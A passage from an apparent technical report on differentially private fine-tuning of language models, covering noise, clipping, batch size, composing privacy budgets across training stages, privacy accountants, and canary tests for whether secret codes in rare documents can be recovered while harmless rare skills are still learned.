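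VaultGemma's developers planned its training run by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from choices made before training. The inputs were the model's size, the number of training steps and the noise-to-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. The developers built on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which modelled the trade-offs between computing power, privacy and performance.

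For each combination of model size and noise-to-batch ratio, the developers ran seven trials with different learning rates and fitted a curve to find the best one. They then trained for five different lengths of time and fitted

loss = E + A / T^α,

where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are constants estimated from the trials. The resulting scaling law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

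The final run used 100,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, so its noise-to-batch ratio was about one in 840,000. The laboratory's 10,000-step example has a noise multiplier of 4 and batches of 1,000 documents, a ratio of one in 250. GPT-2 failed to learn the invented facts at a ratio of about one in 90.

A low noise-to-batch ratio helps the model learn what many records share. The loss in the scaling law is an average over all text, so it does not predict whether the model will learn a fact from one sequence. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data filled sequences of 1,024 tokens, VaultGemma used each sequence about four times. By the formula from the previous section, the signal from a single sequence would then be only about 2% of the noise in its direction.

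### Batch size, steps and learning rate

Larger batches can help a model learn both common and rare lessons, provided the laboratory does not cut too many training steps to make up for the larger batches. Common lessons benefit because training sums many similar gradients before adding the noise, while a lone document benefits because its signal-to-noise ratio gets closer to mu.

Suppose the laboratory makes three passes over its corpus and wants a mu of 2. In the extreme case, every batch contains the whole corpus, so training takes only three steps and the required sigma is 0.87. The lone document can contribute up to 3C in total against accumulated noise of 1.5C, so its ratio is 2, the same as mu. With small batches, the ratio can be much lower than mu, as in Kulynych and colleagues' sentiment experiment.

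But three steps are too few for a model to learn much. The laboratory would have to make more passes over the data, add more noise to stay within its privacy budget, and pay for the extra computing.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) examines how much private models memorise in practice when their formal guarantees are the same but their training settings differ. Increasing any one of the batch size, number of steps or learning rate, while keeping the other two fixed, increased memorisation. With a fixed amount of computing, doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps reduced it.

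Memorised secrets are an imperfect proxy for useful rare knowledge, but both require the model to retain something from a few records. The results therefore suggest that larger batches help rare content when total compute also increases. If the laboratory takes fewer steps to offset the larger batches, average performance may improve while rare content does not. Settings that help the model learn the calibration routine may also make the codes easier to recover in practice, although the limit set by mu stays the same.

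Training for more steps has mixed effects. For a fixed privacy budget, quadrupling the steps requires about twice as much noise in each. A lone document's total contribution to the updates and the accumulated noise both grow fourfold, so their ratio does not change. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for test error, the noise grows with the number of steps while the signal stays fixed, so longer training eventually makes the result worse. *Empirical Privacy Variance* nevertheless found more memorisation in longer runs. Both can be true if extra steps help a model learn a record and mostly add noise once it has.

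The learning rate determines how far the model's weights move before training ends, but it does not affect the signal-to-noise ratio. When *Empirical Privacy Variance* held the product of compute and learning rate constant, a smaller learning rate and a longer run led to less memorisation. A learning rate that is too low may therefore keep the model from learning from rare records, while one that is too high lets the noise damage the model. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* notes that the noise makes training less stable.

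VaultGemma's developers chose the learning rate that gave the lowest average loss, which may not be the best one for rare facts. The laboratory could try a few learning rates and test each resulting model on the laboratory's calibration routine, but trial runs on the private documents also use up privacy budget.

### Clipping norm

The noise multiplier σ limits how much a single document can stand out from the noise, whatever the clipping length C. Suppose an ordinary document has a gradient of length 1 and the hazardous document, which the model predicts badly, has one of length 10. If C is 1, each document contributes 1 and the noise is σ. If C is 10, the hazardous document contributes 10, the ordinary one still contributes 1, and the noise is 10σ. Relative to the noise, raising C from 1 to 10 leaves the hazardous document's signal unchanged and cuts the ordinary document's by nine-tenths.

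A small clipping threshold C often improves average performance because it reduces the added noise. It can still weaken learning from a rare hazardous document if ordinary documents push the model in the opposite direction. For example, if the hazardous document's gradient has a norm of at least 10 and each ordinary document's has a norm of 1, the hazardous document can offset ten ordinary documents when C is 10, but only one when C is 1. Once C exceeds every gradient's norm, raising it further only adds noise.

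Some methods adjust clipping and noise during training. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that sets a separate clipping length for each part of a LoRA adapter and changes the overall noise as training proceeds. They tested it on four models with an epsilon between 0.5 and 8, using artificial medical notes. Perplexity was on average 5.4% lower than with the best competing method, but the median improvement was 2.3%. A 30.5% improvement for GPT-2 at an epsilon of 0.5 raised the average considerably.

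The notes also contained ten random codes. Text generated by the models resembled these codes no more than text from competing methods did, so there was no sign that the better average came with extra memorisation. Khadangi and colleagues did not test whether the controller helps a model learn harmless rare facts.

The controller chooses its settings using losses and gradient lengths from the private data before noise is added, but the privacy accounting described for the method covers only the noisy training updates. The laboratory should not adopt the method without a proof that the privacy guarantee also covers the controller's choices.

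Ramesh and colleagues tested another adaptive method, ANADP, on new facts. It adds less noise to weights that seem important and more to others. On AI topics, it scored 33.5 at epsilon 16 and 32.0 at epsilon 8, almost the same as standard DP-SGD. The researchers also found gaps in its privacy proof, partly because the method uses private gradients to allocate the noise.

### Adapters or full fine-tuning

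An adapter such as LoRA has far fewer trainable weights than the full model, so the total noise is smaller. For the smallest GPT-2, a typical LoRA adapter has about 300,000 weights, compared with the 85 million trained in the invented-fact test. At the same sigma and C, this makes the noise vector about 17 times shorter. The noise in the direction of any one lesson stays the same, however, and the adapter may be less able to represent that lesson.

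In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) tested two sizes of GPT-2 and judged that full fine-tuning gave the best balance between perplexity and resistance to attacks, though its advantage was slight. LoRA preserved performance best among the adapters. Prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes alongside its input, became much worse under private training.

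These results measure average perplexity on Wikipedia and news text, so they do not show whether full fine-tuning teaches more rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues used LoRA for all their GPT-J models because full private fine-tuning needed too much memory. Their comparison isolates the effect of private training with LoRA but does not show how the results would change without LoRA.

Settings within the adapter also matter. Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the adapter's effect on the model by 128 in private training and by 8 in ordinary training. A larger multiplier increases the adapter's gradients, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise until the gradients reach the clipping length. Beyond that point, it amplifies the noise as much as the signal, much like a higher learning rate.

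They also found that the signal was strongest in the adapter's value matrices, especially those in the early and middle layers. These matrices determine what information passes from one word to another. Training only the value matrices reduced the training loss about as much as training the query matrices as well, which help determine where the model looks for information. Limiting training to the value matrices could therefore avoid some noise, but the team compared only training loss, not factual scores.

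### Corpus size

Adding ordinary documents mainly improves common knowledge. Suppose the laboratory expands its corpus from 100,000 to a million documents, increases the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 and leaves sigma and the number of steps unchanged. Each document is still in 1% of the batches, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. The signal relative to the noise grows tenfold for a lesson that appears in a fifth of the documents, but does not grow for a lesson that appears in only one.

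Zhang and colleagues' analysis leads to the same conclusion. If the privacy budget is fixed, the size of the whole corpus cancels out of the noise term in their formula, and the number of examples in the class matters instead. To teach the calibration routine, the laboratory should therefore look for more documents about that routine, each without the code or with an unrelated one, rather than simply enlarge the corpus.

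Adding ordinary documents can still help indirectly. It lets the laboratory use larger batches without including each document more often, and it may teach the model vocabulary and methods that make the rare material easier to learn. The 20,000 extra articles in the GPT-J experiment allowed larger batches. Ramesh and colleagues did not vary the number of extra articles, so the experiment does not show how much they helped.

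### A stronger base model

A better base model is the most promising way to keep rare capabilities, mainly because it has less to learn from each record. At an epsilon of 8, privately fine-tuned GPT-J scored 1.4 points above the original model on science topics, many of which were partly familiar, but 1.3 points below it on the newer AI topics. If the second account of the invented-fact test is correct, pretraining also reduced the number of repetitions needed at an epsilon of 1,311 from 30 per epoch to seven. Pretraining was no longer enough at an epsilon of 13.

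Increasing model size alone may improve average performance more than performance on rare content. Du and colleagues found that the larger GPT-2 had lower perplexity than the smaller one at the same epsilon, except with prefix-tuning, but it also memorised a repeated canary less.

In private pretraining from scratch, a larger model can be a poor use of computing power. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues imply that a training run of 10^22 arithmetic operations should use about 100 million weights with privacy and about ten billion without it. This is not a reason for the laboratory to fine-tune a small model, since it can start from a large one that someone else has already trained.

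GPT-2 and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021. Current open models contain much more knowledge, so they may need only a small adjustment where GPT-J had to learn a new subject. The measured losses are therefore probably too high for capabilities that build on existing knowledge. They are more relevant to a procedure with many arbitrary settings that appear only in the laboratory's documents, because a stronger base model cannot predict those settings either.

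## Adding up privacy loss across fine-tuning stages

So far, the laboratory has trained its model in a single private run. Most language models are trained in several stages, and the same document can be used in more than one. The laboratory might first continue pretraining on its raw documents, then use supervised fine-tuning on questions with model answers. Next, it might use preference or reinforcement learning to train the model on ratings or scores of candidate answers. Finally, it might distill the finished model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Each stage that uses a hazardous document can reveal more about it, so the privacy budget has to cover all of those stages.

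### Combining stages that use the same record

Composition is the rule for adding up privacy loss when several stages use the same record. For Gaussian guarantees, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves that

μ (total) = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²).

Four stages that each have a mu of 1 have a combined mu of 2. At a delta of 0.00001, each stage has an epsilon of about 4.4. Adding the four epsilons would give 17.5, but the combined mu of 2 corresponds to an epsilon of only 10.

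The total grows slowly because each stage adds fresh noise. Suppose an attacker gets one clue from each of the four models, and the document shifts each clue by 1 against noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the clues are added up, the shift is 4, but the noise partly cancels and its standard deviation is only 2, so the combined mu is 2. Four copies of a document within one stage are worse because they also produce a shift of 4, but the noise is added only once and its standard deviation stays at 1, so the combined mu is 4.

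The rule still holds if the laboratory designs each stage, and even sets its budget, after seeing the results of earlier stages. According to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), the root of the summed squares only has to stay within the total in every possible case. If the total is 2 and the first stage uses 1.2, the remaining stages can use up to 1.6, combined by the same rule.

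### Separate records, later stages and unprotected stages

If every stage uses different documents, each document is exposed only once, so the whole process has the same guarantee as its weakest stage. For example, four stages with a mu of 1, each on a separate quarter of the corpus, still give every document a mu of 1.

The laboratory must assign each document to a stage by looking at that document alone. If it instead sent the 10,000 best-written documents to supervised fine-tuning, adding one document could push another into a different stage and change the data for both stages.

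The rule for separate documents can also fail when differential privacy is defined by replacing one record with another. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each stage publishes only the number of records it used. Replacing a record within a stage's dataset doesn't change the dataset's size, so each stage seems perfectly private. But if the new record belongs to a different stage from the old one, two of the published counts change. The laboratory's guarantee is for adding or removing a record, so it avoids this problem.

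A code that appears in two records loses less privacy when the records are in separate stages than when they are in the same one. If the protocol appears only in the first stage and the email only in the second, and each stage has a mu of 1, the code has a mu of 1.41. It would be 2 if both were in the same stage. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for Gaussian guarantees on separate data.

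A later stage adds no privacy loss for a document it never uses. This follows from the post-processing property, which means that further calculations on a private result can't weaken its guarantee unless they use the original data again. The laboratory can therefore compress the private model or train it further on public text without using more of the privacy budget.

A single training stage that uses the document without differential privacy removes the guarantee, because that stage has no finite mu. This is true whatever the order of the stages, so private reinforcement learning cannot restore the guarantee for a code that was in the data for non-private supervised fine-tuning. Indirect uses also add to the privacy loss, such as training a filter on the hazardous documents and using it to choose other training data.

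### Keeping a ledger for each code

The laboratory can keep track of all this with a ledger:

1. List every run that read private data, including abandoned trials, filters and reward models, and every checkpoint or dataset released from those runs.
2. For each hazardous cluster, mark the runs that used any of its documents or anything derived from them, such as exam questions based on the protocol.
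3. In each marked run, count the privacy units that contain the code and multiply the run's mu by that number.
4. Square the results, add them up and take the square root.

The third step is necessary because different stages often protect different units. One epsilon may limit the influence of a single sequence and another that of a single preference pair, so the laboratory cannot simply add them. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues solve this by measuring how much each stage's data would change, in that stage's own units, if the protected content were removed.

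The table applies the procedure to the code that appears in the protocol, the draft and the email. It assumes that the laboratory did not combine these three documents into one cluster before training.

| Stage | Privacy unit | Units that contain the code | Reported mu | mu for the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1,024-token sequence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Document | 3 | 1 | 3 |
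| Preference learning | Prompt with two answers and a label | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompt with its reference answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation on public prompts | None | 0 | None | 0 |

The code's total mu is √(16 + 9 + 1), or about 5.1, so an attacker with 1,000 guesses could have up to an 18% chance of guessing the code. Someone who combined the reported values without checking their units would get a mu of 1.8 and would put the limit on the attacker's chance at about 1 in 100,000. If each stage allowed only one clipped contribution per cluster, the code's mu would be 1.5 and the limit would be about 3 in a million.

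### Preference learning

A preference record usually contains a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one, and some private methods protect only the label. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* for data in which the text is public but the annotator's opinion is sensitive. They randomise only the part of the update that depends on the label, which preserves more quality than adding noise to the whole gradient. They used the method on models with up to 32 billion weights. But if one of the answers contains a hazardous code, the guarantee does not cover it, so this stage must be entered in the ledger as ordinary training on the text.

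Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the prompt, both answers and the label together. They apply differential privacy only to the reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. They then use the reward model to choose among answers from a fixed reference model. This step is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. If they had also trained the final model on the private records, they would have needed to add more noise or divide the privacy budget between the two stages. On a public dataset of human preferences, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every budget they tested.

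For the laboratory, this saving depends on the rest of the process. If ordinary fine-tuning has already taught the reference model a code, a private reward model does not help. If the prompts for the final stage come from hazardous documents, that stage uses those documents again.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems and a program checks the answers. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) presents a private version that generates eight answers per problem, combines them into one gradient, and clips that gradient once to norm C. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would let one problem contribute up to 8C to the update, as much as eight copies of a record would.

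A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained privately at an epsilon of 8 for each problem, gained 2.5 percentage points in accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 3.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems. These gains were 85% and 90% of those from ordinary reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, private training achieved only 45% of the ordinary gain.

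The results on MATH suggest that the model mostly learned to use abilities it already had. All of its improvement came from problems that the original model had not answered in the required format. When the team also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain fell to 1.3 points.

Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor use of the privacy budget for teaching a routine the model has not already learned. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, this method does not train the model to favor any of them over the others. If the model has a one in a million chance of producing the routine, it will almost never receive a reward for it, yet the stage's full mu is still added to the hazardous document's privacy loss.

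Private supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did not measurably improve either mathematics score. On CommonsenseQA, where the training answers were four tokens long, it raised accuracy by about 5 points, as much as reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in a long solution, most of the limited signal goes into the derivation and little into the answer. The laboratory may therefore do better to turn the calibration routine into a short question and answer for supervised fine-tuning. It should keep the question in the same cluster as the original document.

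### Distillation and synthetic data

Distilling a privately trained teacher on public prompts adds no privacy loss. If the prompts come from the private documents, the student also needs private training, and the total mu is the square root of the sum of the squares of the teacher's and student's mu values.

*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) trains the student with DP-SGD while a fixed teacher grades the student's own text token by token. At an epsilon of 2, perplexity on Yelp reviews was 41.7, compared with 44.2 for distillation through private synthetic text. For the laboratory, noise in the student's training would not be enough if the teacher had learned the codes without protection, because the teacher could pass on a code through its grades on any number of other records.

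Synthetic data has the same privacy guarantee as the model that generated it. If that model has a mu of 2 for a hazardous document, any amount of text it generates without further access to the document also has a combined mu of 2. The laboratory can then train other models on this text without differential privacy. But if it compares the synthetic text with the original documents and keeps the closest matches, it uses the documents again and has to account for the privacy loss from that step.

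### Tuning runs and checkpoints

Pilot runs also use up the privacy budget, because the settings the laboratory chooses depend on the data. Zhao and colleagues' epsilon leaves out the pilot runs they used to choose their settings. They describe this omission as normal practice in private fine-tuning. The laboratory cannot leave out its pilot runs if its limit on recovery is to hold for the whole process.

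*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) sets aside half of the total mu for choosing a learning rate. Each trial trains on one part of the data and measures a noisy loss on a separate part. With a total mu of 2, the search uses 1, which leaves √(4 − 1), or 1.73, for the final run. That run needs only about 15% more noise than it would without the search.

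*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes an earlier result for pure differential privacy. If a search consists of a random number of runs and each run is ε-differentially private, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. The paper's own method sets the learning rate automatically within a single run to avoid this increase.

Only a few of the laboratory's records are hazardous, so it can run all its trials without those clusters. The chosen settings then do not depend on the codes, and the search adds no privacy loss for them. This does not protect hazards that nobody has recognised. The best settings for ordinary documents may also be poor ones for rare material, so the laboratory could include an invented harmless routine in the trials and check how well the model learns it.

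Releasing intermediate checkpoints from one private run adds no privacy loss, because the standard accounting already covers all of them. Choosing the best checkpoint with a public test adds none either, but choosing it by its score on the hazardous documents does, because that uses the documents again. If the laboratory trains two models separately on the same document and releases both, it has to count two stages. Zhao and colleagues also warn against publishing recovery files that contain the state of the random number generator, since anyone who could reconstruct the noise could remove it.

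### Privacy accountants and sampling

As with a single run, the laboratory should use the square-root rule for planning and a numerical accountant for the final figure, because the privacy loss of DP-SGD is only approximately Gaussian.

The privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely an outcome is with the record than without it. An accountant calculates the distribution of this loss for one step. The losses from successive steps add up, so it can combine thousands of steps from several stages, even when each stage has its own noise and sampling probability. According to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026), such methods compute the guarantee to within a small error. Zhao and colleagues used an accountant that rounds every approximation so that the reported epsilon cannot be too low.

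The accountant needs each stage's sampling probability, noise multiplier and number of steps. One epsilon-delta pair per stage is not enough, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* shows that no single pair can exactly describe the combined guarantee. The laboratory also cannot convert a single pair back into mu, because algorithms with the same epsilon and delta may have different values of mu or none at all.

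Even a precise accountant gives the wrong privacy loss if the training program doesn't select batches the way the accountant assumes. The usual assumption is Poisson sampling, as in the version of DP-SGD described earlier, where each record enters each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the data and divide it into equal batches, which is faster. Each record then appears exactly once per pass, so an attacker is less uncertain about when it was used. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that shuffling can make the true guarantee substantially weaker than a reported one calculated for Poisson sampling.

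Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference by repeatedly training models with and without a chosen record and trying to tell them apart. For a small image classifier with a reported epsilon of 1, they measured an epsilon of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. At a delta of 0.00001, this is equivalent to raising mu from about 0.27 to 0.81, the same increase as from including three copies of the record instead of one. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value but does not prove it. Two careless forms of shuffling were worse, and one had a measured epsilon of 1 against a reported 0.1. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but the guarantee is supposed to cover those cases too.

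Some newer programs use random allocation, which assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, found that the Poisson formulas remain valid for some summary measures of privacy loss under this method, but not for the full distribution. A figure that is correct at one epsilon can therefore give a wrong total when the accountant combines it with figures from other stages. The laboratory can assume a somewhat higher sampling probability, for which the Poisson formulas are valid, or use an accountant designed for random allocation.

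*Counting on Dummies* (2026) describes a way to limit batch size while keeping Poisson sampling. If a batch is too large, the program keeps a random subset, and the privacy accounting includes this step. The paper also notes that existing analyses of random allocation assume outsiders do not know how many real records each batch contains. A laboratory that relies on one of these analyses should keep those counts out of its published training logs.

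### Records that the base model has already seen

If a record was in the base model's original training data, the process as a whole usually has no privacy guarantee for it, because that stage was usually ordinary training. Private fine-tuning still limits how much more the finished model reveals than the base model did. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 guesses has a 1% chance of getting the code from the base model. Fine-tuning at a mu of 2 raises this chance to at most 37%. The limit is 3 in 100,000 for a code that the base model has never seen.

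Most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so the laboratory often cannot check for overlap directly and has to rely on the baseline estimate from the base model's answers. Later training can also make memorised data easier to extract. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on harmless facts had this effect on personal data that a model had already memorised.

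In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested whether familiar data is easier to detect after private fine-tuning. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and scored membership attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At an epsilon of 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 for text from the same sources as the pretraining data and 0.73 for unfamiliar text. Books used in pretraining were no easier to detect than unused books from the same collection (0.76 versus 0.77).

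These differences are weak evidence. At an epsilon of 0.1, the same attack still scored 0.64 on familiar sources and 0.61 on unfamiliar ones. A correctly implemented guarantee would limit the expected score to about 0.525, so part of the result must come from something else, such as a flaw in the privacy protection or in how the attack compared the texts. The test also measured only whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, not whether anyone could recover its contents.

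*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that tampering with the base model or publishing a copy of the data with the secrets removed can also make it easier to recover those secrets from a privately fine-tuned model.

### One private stage or four

Suppose the laboratory allows a total mu of 2 for a hazardous document. It can use the document in one stage or divide the budget equally among four stages, each with a mu of 1. The table applies Che and colleagues' bound to the code and to the harmless calibration routine.

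| Highest possible result | After one of the four stages | After all four stages, or one stage at mu = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the code with one guess | 7 in 10 billion | 2.2 in 10 million |
| Naming the code with 1,000 guesses | 2.7 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Answering a four-option question | 63% | 91% |
| Getting all ten steps of a routine right | 0.009% | 0.3% |
| Average information about the document | 0.7 bits | 2.9 bits |

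Dividing the budget across four stages does not reduce the limit on recovery, because an attacker may be able to combine what the stages reveal. In theory, it does not reduce the capability either if every stage trains the same capability in the same way and the model forgets nothing, because the stages' signals then also combine to a mu of 2.

Real stages seldom work this way. If only supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions about the routine, the ceiling is 63%, and the other three stages use privacy budget without improving the answers. The model may also forget part of what it learned. If each new stage halves the effect of all the earlier ones, including their noise, the combined signal is 1.63 times the noise instead of twice, and the ceiling falls from 91% to 83%.

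The laboratory should therefore normally use a hazardous document only in the stage that teaches the capability most directly. If it cannot keep the document out of the other stages, it can divide the budget unequally. For example, a mu of 1.8 for supervised fine-tuning leaves about 0.5 for each of the other three stages, and gives the supervised stage alone a ceiling of 87%. An even split makes sense only if the capability depends on several stages, and even then the later stages may be able to use questions that do not come from the hazardous document.

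The case for putting documents in one stage is stronger when several teach the same routine but contain different codes. In the earlier example, eight such documents, each with a mu of 0.25, had a combined mu of 2 in one stage, which allowed up to 91% accuracy on the four-option question. If the laboratory instead puts two of them in each of four stages, the routine has a mu of 0.5 per stage and only 1 in total, which lowers the ceiling to 63%. Each code has a mu of 0.25 either way, so putting all eight documents in one stage can improve the capability without making any code easier to recover.

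## Testing the trained model for recovery and for capability

A privacy accountant calculates how much a trained model could reveal, assuming the training software worked as intended. The laboratory still has to check that assumption and find out whether the model learned anything useful from its rare documents. The laboratory can do both with one set of invented documents, each containing a random code that the model should not reveal and a harmless routine that it should learn.

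### Planting the canaries

The test could run as follows.

1. The laboratory writes several hundred canary documents in the style of its own protocols. Each has a new 40-bit code and describes how to calibrate a fictional instrument, so that nobody mistakes the routine for real advice.
2. It plants a random selection in the training data and holds out the rest.
3. Most planted documents appear once. Smaller groups appear two, five, ten or fifty times, to stand in for copies that the search missed, so the laboratory must leave them out of its clustering.
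4. It trains the model with exactly the settings it plans to use for the release.
5. It asks for each code in several ways, such as with the sentence that led up to it and with a plain question, and draws many answers to each prompt. A code counts as recovered if it is among the 1,000 candidates that the worksheet allows.
6. It repeats the attack for the held-out codes. Recovering one of those would reveal a fault in the test, because the model never saw them.

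Whether a test recovers the code depends on how many answers are sampled. If the model gives the right code 1% of the time, a sample of ten answers will miss it about nine times in ten, while a sample of 1,000 will almost always include it.

The laboratory also has the weights, so it can calculate the probability the model assigns to each code by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This can reveal leaks too faint for sampling to detect. At a mu of 2, the model can carry at most 2.9 bits about a document on average, so its probability for a planted single-copy code should exceed chance by no more than 2.9 bits, averaged over many such codes. A larger average would point to a fault in the software or the accounting.

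### Secrets repeated up to fifty times

Noor and colleagues ran the recovery half of such a test on four models. They used different secrets at each copy count and held out 1,000 similar ones. They trained each model with ordinary training, with clipping alone, and with clipping plus noise at an epsilon of 5, keeping the learning rate, batch size and number of passes the same. The table shows the share of secrets that appeared in the model's most likely answer, averaged over three runs.

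| Model | Ordinary, 10 copies | Ordinary, 50 copies | Clipping only, 10 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | Private, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% | 100% | 40.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 45.8% | 0% | 45.0% | 0% |

Clipping partly protected LLaMA and Gemma-2 when the training data held ten copies of each secret, but not when it held fifty. At fifty copies, Gemma-3 revealed more secrets with clipping than without it. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the data that Noor and colleagues used to fine-tune it. With noise, all 9,600 attempts to recover a secret failed, and drawing ten random answers per secret also recovered nothing.

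The noise lowered accuracy substantially. The next table gives accuracy on language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on sorting news stories into four topics.

| Model | Language inference, clipping only | Language inference, private | News topics, clipping only | News topics, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.474 | 0.906 | 0.778 |
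| Gemma-2-2B | 0.863 | 0.738 | 0.906 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.783 | 0.580 | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.639 | 0.324 | 0.891 | 0.478 |

On language inference, private VaultGemma did no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Clipping without noise gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, or higher, so the noise accounts for the loss.

Part of this drop in performance probably comes from the training settings. All three methods used the same low learning rate and batches of 64, which is small for private training. In separate runs with settings chosen for each model, private Gemma-3 reached 0.724 on language inference at the same epsilon and Gemma-2 reached 0.792, but LLaMA stayed at 0.472. The attacks on these private models also failed at one, ten and fifty copies, even with epsilon raised to 8.

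The separate runs are more worrying for a laboratory considering ordinary training. Without differential privacy, Gemma-3 revealed 30% of the secrets that appeared only once, although this share varied widely between runs. Gemma-2 revealed 7% and VaultGemma 4%. A secret can therefore be recovered even if it appears only once, and the choice of settings can matter as much as the number of copies.

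### What zero recoveries can show

The 9,600 attempts are spread across four models and six copy counts, with only 240 attempts per model at fifty copies. If these were independent, seeing no successes would still be compatible with a true recovery rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To confirm by testing alone that the risk is no higher than one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million canaries and no recoveries, so only the privacy guarantee can support a limit that low.

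A failed attack is informative only if the same attack works on an unprotected model. In the matched runs, the attack recovered no single-copy secrets from three of the four models even after ordinary training, so its failure to recover any after private training is very weak evidence that the noise protected them. Its failure after private training on secrets repeated ten and fifty times is better evidence that the noise had an effect.

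However, the privacy guarantee does not explain the result at fifty copies. An epsilon of 5 at a delta of 0.00001 corresponds to a mu of about 1.1 for one record, and therefore 56 for fifty copies, which is too high to limit recovery in practice. The private models probably learned very little from the planted records, since they predicted those secrets hardly any better than the held-out ones. With more efficient training at the same epsilon, a model might learn more, but heavily repeated secrets might also become recoverable.

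Che and colleagues measured near-zero memorisation in a private model across 28 combinations of epsilon and copy count, but only eight of these could have clearly shown a violation of the theoretical limit. In the other 20, the limit was too high or the measurement too imprecise. When they trained without noise, the average memorisation score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight copies, so their method could detect memorisation.

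### Guessable and misleading canaries

Recovering a canary is evidence of a leak only if the attacker was unlikely to guess it. Che and colleagues illustrated this with a model trained at an epsilon of 4. For one guess and a tolerated risk of 10%, their entropy rule requires a secret of at least 9.1 bits. Guessing from prior knowledge alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below this threshold and none of the 39 above it. The private model revealed none in either group. Counting the successful guesses as leaks would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model's privacy protection had failed.

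A test disproves a claimed guarantee only if its success rate exceeds the guarantee's limit for that baseline by more than sampling error could explain. For the temperature with twenty equally likely values, a mu of 2 allows a 64% success rate with one guess, so a 60% rate would be consistent with the guarantee. A 40-bit code in a single document is a much stronger test. With 1,000 guesses per code, the limit is 3 in 100,000, so the chance of recovering even one of 200 such codes is at most 0.6%. A single recovery would be a good reason to suspect a fault in the software or the accounting, or an unnoticed copy of the document.

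A random code can still be a poor canary if the training prompt contains it. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only the answer, using the prompt as context, so the model can copy a code that appears in both. *Unmasking the Secret Code* compares canaries of this kind with canaries whose code is removed from the prompt. After 64 repetitions with the code in the training prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-20B still ranked the typical code no higher than about 4,350th out of 10,000 possibilities when tested with prompts that omitted it. With the code removed from the training prompts, the typical code ranked first after 16 repetitions.

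Codes should therefore appear in the laboratory's canaries in the same way as they do in the hazardous documents. A model trained on raw protocols has to predict each code from the preceding text, but if it trains on questions about a protocol, some prompts may already contain the code. In that case, canaries whose prompts omit the code would overstate the risk.

A canary's timing and the other canaries in the data also affect how easily it is recovered. With a constant learning rate, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its typical rank in Qwen3-1.7B from about 1,040th to 90th. In GPT-OSS-20B, the typical code with four copies ranked about 970th when all canaries had four copies, but first when other canaries had more. Mixing copy counts, as Noor and colleagues did, may therefore make secrets with few copies look easier to recover. The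 laboratory could check this by training a second model with only single-copy canaries. The effects may be smaller under private training, which these experiments did not use.

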